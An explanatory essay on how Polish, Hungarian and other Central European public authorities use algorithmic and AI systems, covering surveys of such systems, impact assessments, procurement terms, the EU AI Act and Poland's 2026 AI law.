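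Random selection is also hard to exploit, even for a fraudster who understands how it works. Hungary's audit directorate for EU funds told the researchers that in most cases it uses monetary unit sampling, in which a project's chance of selection rises with the amount of money in it. If auditors draw one unit from every 10 million forints, a project worth 5 million has a 50% chance of an audit. Splitting it into five projects of 1 million gives each a 10% chance, but the expected number of audits is still one half.

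There is a case for keeping some thresholds and weights secret while a system is in use, but it doesn't cover everything else about the system. ePaństwo did not ask the anti-corruption bureau for the detection rules. The bureau could black out any technical details in a contract, but knowing the price of the software would not help a company cheat when applying for a subsidy. The authorities could publish the types of data STIR uses and the number of accounts they froze by mistake.

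An independent audit could cover what has to stay secret. An auditor with security clearance could take the accounts that STIR had flagged, find out which owners had committed fraud, and publish the error rate without revealing the rules. The public would have to trust the auditor, which is not ideal, but at present it has to trust the people who run the system. As Zemełka points out, Poland also lacks an independent body that could quickly confirm whether officials had good reason to classify something, so applicants have to go to court.

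The town of Konstancin-Jeziorna refused to tell Watchdog Polska which AI tools it used, citing the security of its computer systems. After a court ordered it in February 2026 to deal with the request, it named the video editor CapCut, Adobe Photoshop and eSesja, none of which had anything to do with protecting computer systems. The case is a good reason not to accept "security" without further explanation, though it doesn't prove that the tax authorities are bluffing about STIR, where the risk is more obvious.

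### From 2019 to 2023

The most visible change by 2021 came from the pandemic. Poland and Hungary had introduced apps that used selfies and location data to check whether people were staying in quarantine. In Hungary the developer proposed the idea to the government, offered the licence for free and had the app ready within five weeks. Governments had also begun to write AI strategies, but the researchers still found no comprehensive legal framework in any of the five countries. They also found that some officials relied on outside companies to understand the tools they were using.

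In 2023 Škop and colleagues reported new examples but no spike in use over the previous two years. This was an impression from the cases they came across, since they did not count systems, and their own Czech chapter describes government agencies as relying on algorithms more and more. The impression is still plausible, because the emergency that had produced the quarantine apps was over and governments seemed to be waiting for the EU's AI rules. An agency that does not know its future legal duties has a reason to put off buying software. The partners adjusted their method in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the finding is weak evidence about the period since then.

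Most of the systems in the 2023 edition of alGOVrithms helped the state control people, through speed checks, face recognition or monitoring of bank accounts. The edition suggested that this might be because governments did not involve citizens, academics or civil society groups in planning. The researchers' own interests may also have contributed, since people worried about human rights are more likely to ask about police cameras than about software for road repairs.

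In 2021 the researchers found that people in Kosovo took the workings of SMIL, the system used to assign judges, for granted. Two years later they called Kosovo the only one of the four countries with systematic, independent control, because the Norwegian Judicial Administration monitored the project and received regular reports. Poland and Hungary had no comparable monitoring, though monitoring a project is much less thorough than checking individual draws.

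### How many systems are there?

The surveys cannot show which countries automate more. Researchers in each country decided which institutions to ask, and authorities could keep a system off the list by refusing or ignoring their requests. The 2021 edition lists nine systems in Hungary and two in Czechia. Hungary may automate more, but Czech agencies were also reluctant to provide information, which could explain the difference. The Polish list has four entries and leaves out both SLPS and STIR, which the 2019 edition had covered.

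Some entries are doubtful as well. The ePaństwo Foundation relied on media reports and the city's website when it included a crowd-detection program in Gdynia. When the researchers asked, the city replied that it did not use that program and that its cameras had built-in video analysis. In Hungary, the police treated a question about their nearly automatic system for traffic fines as a question about fully automatic decisions, and answered that the system was outside the scope of the research.

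Watchdog Polska took a much broader approach within one country. In the summer of 2025 it sent the same information request to 5,480 institutions, including every municipality and ministry. By 8 April 2026 it had recorded 4,042 replies, or 74%, and 9% of those declared some use of AI. Zemełka gives these figures for some of the main groups:

| Type of institution | Replied | Declared AI use, among replies |
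| --- | --- | --- |
| All municipalities | 82% | 8% |
| Cities with county status | 85% | 34% |
| County offices | 84% | 14% |
| Central bodies | 78% | 20% |
| Provincial and Warsaw police | 100% | at least 18% |
| Hospitals | 35% | 7% |

About 360 institutions declared AI use. The share among all the institutions asked would be just under 7% if none of the roughly 1,440 non-respondents used it, and about 33% if all of them did. This range assumes that the replies were accurate, but some were not. Three municipalities denied using AI and then, within days or weeks, sent Watchdog refusals that cited non-existent legal provisions and showed other signs of machine-written text, such as a placeholder where the municipality's name belonged. In a separate study by the research institute NASK, 46% of officials had used generative AI for work in the previous six months. Only 20 of the 2,027 municipalities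 that replied had internal rules for such tools.

Some types of institution with a lot of power over individuals rarely replied. One of 14 provincial tax offices did, and none of the nine centres for foreigners. The Internal Security Agency refused to say whether it used AI, arguing that any answer could reveal its methods. Zemełka takes the refusal as a sign that it does, since otherwise it would have no reason to refuse. The inference is weak, because if the agency refused only when it used AI, each refusal would reveal that it did.

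Watchdog's figures are much better than the alGOVrithms lists for estimating how many public bodies admit to using AI. But they count a council that uses AI to transcribe its meetings and can miss a simple program that decides who gets a benefit. Watchdog's requests also uncovered no potentially dangerous system that it didn't already know about. Looking closely at individual cases, as the alGOVrithms researchers did, seems to be a better way to find such systems.

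The wording of the question also affects which systems institutions can leave out. Watchdog used the AI Act's definition, and some offices read it narrowly. ZUS, Poland's social insurance institution, has a model that predicts how likely it is that something is wrong with a sick-leave certificate. Doctors can consider the score when choosing which certificates to check. ZUS mentioned the model in its first reply but left it out of its answer to a later, more detailed request. When Watchdog asked about it specifically, ZUS answered in part but maintained that the model was not AI under the Act, so it does not feel obliged to classify the model's risks or assess its effect on fundamental rights. Zemełka suspects that offices are becoming less willing to admit what they use because these duties will soon apply. The alGOVrithms definition would cover the model whether or not it is AI, because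 the score can affect whose sick leave the state questions.

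## His proposals and the rules Poland and the EU adopted

The alGOVrithms researchers wanted rules for any software that public authorities use to make decisions about people, whether or not it counts as AI. In 2019 Škop, Izdebski and their co-authors recommended a coordinating body in each government, a legal framework, ethical guidelines, impact assessments and compulsory external audits. They also wanted transparency clauses in software contracts, explanations of how the algorithms work, a way for people to challenge decisions, and a role for civil society groups and outside experts throughout a system's development.

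The later editions were more specific. In 2021 the ePaństwo Foundation proposed a regulator that would audit systems and report on abuses every year, and at least two trained people in every institution that uses information technology. In 2023 Škop and colleagues wrote that an authority should release the algorithm and its source code, and explain on its website which data the algorithm uses, how it combines them, who made it, who is responsible for it and how to complain. For Poland, they wanted a law that imposed these duties, with narrow exceptions for security and business secrets, and made impact assessments compulsory. They also wanted institutions to announce plans to buy or build such systems well in advance, because people have much less chance of changing a system after the contract is signed.

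In his March 2023 essay, Izdebski also proposed national digital-rights ombudsmen. He thought agencies should first ask whether they need the software, since a public consultation platform won't help if few people took part because officials announced the debates too late. He wanted officials to learn what data their tools use and what errors people have already reported. He cited the state auditors' finding that much of the training for SLPS, the system that assigns judges to cases, took place only a year and a half after the system's introduction.

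### An assessment and a contract for Wrocław's nurseries

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review that an authority carries out before it starts using a system. Izdebski compares it to the assessments that many governments prepare for draft laws, which cover the people affected, the costs, the alternatives and the indicators of success.

In Wrocław, software from an outside company assigned hundreds of children to the wrong preschools. An assessment would have required city officials to plan a test and to write down what problem the program was meant to solve and why clerks with a published list of criteria couldn't solve it. For example, if officials had run 5,000 of the previous year's applications through the program and 100 results had differed from the clerks' decisions, they could have checked whether the clerk or the program was wrong in each case before any child lost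 a place. Such errors are much harder to fix after term starts, because another child already has the place. The assessment would also have named an official responsible for mistakes, so that parents had someone to turn to other than the company.

The city would have needed the company's cooperation for much of this, and could have required it in the contract. Izdebski points out that a public buyer has considerable freedom to set the terms. Wrocław could have limited the data the program used, specified who was responsible for its accuracy, and required the company to open the source code to everyone, or to independent experts for periodic inspection. A duty to provide a breakdown of any child's score within a few days would also be useful, because a parent could check it without reading any code. The breakdown might show 30 points for two working parents and 10 for a sibling, against a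 threshold of 45.

These terms belong in the tender documents, because a company that already has the contract has little reason to accept them. For the same reason, the ePaństwo Foundation wanted national purchasing standards that would limit trade-secret clauses. In 2018, the London borough of Hackney used a program to identify families who might need help. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Paszcza, 2023) reports that the private developer kept the risk indicators secret as commercially sensitive information, and that the council eventually gave up the system.

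Izdebski warns that a badly done assessment could "simply lend a façade of legitimacy to official decisions." This is a serious weakness, because officials who have already chosen a program have an incentive to rate its risks as low. Wrocław could have rated the risk of wrong placements as "low", listed "testing by the supplier" as the safeguard, gone ahead, and later shown the document to angry parents. Publishing the assessment would let outsiders object, and a numerical test result is harder to fudge than a rating. It would be even better for someone other than the buyer to make the final judgment.

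### Poland's promises and Moje Państwo's tool

The Polish government adopted an AI development policy at the end of December 2020, according to Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues. The ePaństwo Foundation dates it to January 2021, when the official gazette published it. The foundation had taken part in the consultations and compared the result with its recommendations from 2019:

| Recommendation | What the policy contained |
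| --- | --- |
| Coordinating body | Only a partial response: a commitment to a legal framework and ethical guidelines |
| Role for civil society and experts | A commitment, with no examples in practice yet |
| Impact assessments | A mandatory self-assessment before use, by the end of 2023 |
| Contract clauses and open source code | No clear commitment, but new licences by 2027 for software made with public money |
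| Explanations | A model explanation of AI-assisted decisions, by the end of 2023 |
| Review and remedy | The possibility of appeal, and protection from system errors |

The self-assessment was to define the problem, the division of responsibility, the possible errors and the countermeasures. The government also promised rules on auditing by the end of 2023. This was close to what the foundation had wanted, except that the policy covered only AI. The foundation wrote that the government had incorporated some of its remarks, then corrected itself to say that, "more realistically", the government had committed to implementing them. The foundation's influence is hard to judge because the European Commission was making similar proposals.

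There is little sign that the promised rules took effect. In March 2023 Škop and colleagues were still calling for compulsory assessments, and the AI law that Poland passed in 2026 contains no general self-assessment for public bodies. A ministry may have issued narrower guidance in between, but Watchdog Polska's later survey found that very few municipalities had internal rules for generative AI. That would be surprising if a mandatory scheme for public administration had been working for two years.

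Izdebski's former organisation meanwhile produced its own assessment tool. By 2021 ePaństwo and the Jagiellonian Club, a Polish think tank, had a template ready for testing. In February 2023 the foundation, by then called Moje Państwo, published a fuller version by Magdalena Siwanowicz-Suska, Monika Kajalidis and Bartosz Paszcza. They took inspiration from a Dutch human-rights assessment and from Canada's assessment, which has been compulsory for the public bodies it covers since 2019. Izdebski is not a named author.

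Officials first complete a form with 14 sections. It covers the legal basis, earlier attempts to solve the problem without automation, the groups affected, whether decisions are reversible, who is responsible for them, and whether the code and audit results will be public. One question is whether the risk is bad enough to abandon the system. The officials then put the system into one of three levels, which determine the safeguards:

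- Level 1 systems have little or no impact. The example is a simple program that distributes citizens' requests among officials according to when they arrived and how many cases each official has.
- Level 2 systems have a moderate impact, and people can appeal and get decisions reversed. The example is a program that issues fines automatically from traffic camera images.
- Level 3 systems can do harm that is difficult to undo. The example is a program that interprets medical images. A person must make the final decision, and at least two different auditors must examine the tool and publish their results.

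Like the level 1 example, SLPS distributes cases according to workload, so the Ministry of Justice could have chosen level 1 for it, even though it affects the right to a fair trial. The form lists the judiciary and human rights among the areas to consider, so an honest official would probably choose a higher level, but the institution that wants the system fills in the form. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues would prefer an independent public body to do the assessment, but accepted self-assessment because Poland had no such body. They recommend publishing the completed forms in an online register, like those of Helsinki and Amsterdam, and note that most of these documents would be public information anyway.

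### Testing his verdict on the EU AI Act

Izdebski wrote that the draft EU AI Act deserved support but would not be enough. National governments would be mainly responsible for enforcing it, so enforcement would depend on the rule of law and technical competence in each country. He added that simpler software that did not meet the definition of AI, such as SLPS, could also threaten people's rights. The final text, which the EU published sixteen months later, supports his point about simpler software and partly addresses a separate complaint that campaigners had about the draft.

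Article 3 of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. SLPS only follows rules written by the ministry, so it is almost certainly not AI under the Act. Even an AI version might not be subject to the strictest duties, because the high-risk category for courts covers systems that help interpret facts and law and does not mention choosing the judge.

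The EU's AI Act treats AI that decides admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Wrocław would therefore have to meet the duties for high-risk systems if it used machine learning to rank children for kindergarten places. The Act would not apply if the city used a program that added up points under rules set by the council, although a faulty program could send just as many children to the wrong place.

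Where a system does count as high-risk, public bodies have substantial duties:

- **Use and oversight.** They must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and tell people that it is being used in decisions about them.
- **Registration.** They must register their use of the system in an EU database. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see.
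- **Fundamental-rights assessment.** Before first use, they must describe the people affected, the risks, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. They send the results to the national supervisor, and a summary goes into the database.
- **Explanation.** A person whom a decision significantly harms can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions in which an official has played a real part.

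The assessment improves on the draft Act. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues had objected that the draft required only the supplier to assess a high-risk system, so a public body that bought one could rely on the supplier's work. A supplier cannot know how a particular welfare office will use its product or who lives in the area. Members of the European Parliament proposed amendments to close this gap, and Article 27 of the final Act largely closes it. However, the public sees only a summary of the assessment, and not even that for police and migration systems, so Izdebski's worry about façades still applies.

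In 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, which were due to start on 2 August that year. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including education, public benefits and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. In practice the right to an explanation is delayed too, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

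### What Poland's Act of 2026 adds

Events so far support Izdebski's point about national enforcement. EU countries were supposed to name their supervisors by August 2025, but Poland did not publish its law until 27 July 2026 (Journal of Laws, item 1003). Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) creates a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the EU Act.

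Parliament appoints the commission's chair for five years. The chair picks two deputies after an open competition, and the authorities for consumer protection, financial supervision, broadcasting and electronic communications name one member each. The data protection authority and the human rights ombudsman have no seat. The law declares the members independent, but the digital affairs ministry supplies the staff, which could be awkward when the commission has to investigate the government. The commission can spend up to 23.74 million zlotys in 2027 to supervise both private companies and public bodies.

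The commission can demand documents and access to computer systems, and can order an authority to stop using a system that directly endangers life, health, safety or fundamental rights. It resembles the regulator that ePaństwo proposed in 2021, but covers only AI. Civil society is represented on an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, whom the commission chooses from candidates nominated by NGOs, universities, trade unions, businesses and public bodies. The council publishes its non-binding opinions and can ask the commission to open a case.

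Anyone can complain to the commission that a system breaks the rules. But only the organisation under investigation is a party to the case, so a parent who complained about a kindergarten system could not use the Act's appeal procedure if the commission sided with the city. Complaining is more a way to report a problem than the remedy the alGOVrithms researchers wanted. The complaints procedure took effect in late October 2026, more than a year before most of the duties it covers.

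An organisation can also pay 150 zlotys for the commission's opinion on how the rules apply to it. If the commission does not reply within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, the applicant's own view legally counts as the commission's opinion. ZUS, the social insurance institution, maintains that its model for checking sick-leave certificates isn't AI. If it requested an opinion and the commission missed the deadline, ZUS's view would stand until the commission changed or withdrew the opinion.

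The EU Act lets each country decide how far to fine public bodies. The Polish law contains no separate rule for them, so on its face the commission can fine a ministry or town on the same terms as a company, up to €15 million for breaking the general duties of those who use high-risk systems. Poland's data protection law caps fines for most public bodies at 100,000 zlotys. Fines under the Polish law go to the state budget, so fining a ministry would mostly move money within the state, while fining a town would leave it with less for schools and roads. A public body that skipped its fundamental-rights assessment might avoid a fine altogether, because the EU's list of breaches with set maximum fines omits that duty and the Polish law refers back to the EU's rules. The commission could still order the body to correct the breach.

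The law does not apply to national defence or to the national-security work of the special services. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates those services, checks their use of AI instead. This oversight is weak because the people responsible for the services also judge them. The Internal Security Agency must at least include a separate section on AI in its activity report. The Central Anticorruption Bureau was one of the special services when it refused to tell ePaństwo about the program that checked Covid subsidies.

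### Would wider duties cost too much?

Extending these duties to all the software Izdebski is concerned about would be expensive. The ePaństwo Foundation itself wrote that national standards should be flexible enough not to deter agencies from buying advanced software. Its chapter on North Macedonia describes public institutions whose resources differ so much that some could advance quickly while others fell behind. If each of Poland's roughly 2,500 municipalities bought one system a year and spent 40 hours assessing it, the assessments would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time officials. A small town might keep its paper forms to avoid the assessment, and delays could cause harm in an emergency such as a pandemic.

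Siwanowicz-Suska argues the opposite in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Magdalena Siwanowicz-Suska, Moje Państwo Foundation*. She says that governments must balance their hopes of using AI to boost the economy against transparency and accountability, and that public bodies would introduce many systems before the EU finished its rules. Errors can also be expensive, often for people who did not make them. Over nine years, the Dutch authorities falsely accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. ePaństwo cites the case but acknowledges that nobody explicitly blamed the algorithms, so it is better evidence that unchecked administrative errors can be costly than that an algorithmic assessment would have saved money.

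Offices could also share much of the work. If 50 towns bought the same nursery program, one could commission a test of the code and the others could check only their own criteria and data. Moje Państwo's form includes a question about assessments of similar systems elsewhere, and the EU Act lets authorities reuse earlier assessments in similar cases. Publishing a plain description and giving people a way to appeal would cost even a small office little, so there is a good case for requiring both for every system that affects people's rights. Two outside audits would be excessive for a village's rubbish-collection software but reasonable for a national program that can freeze bank accounts.
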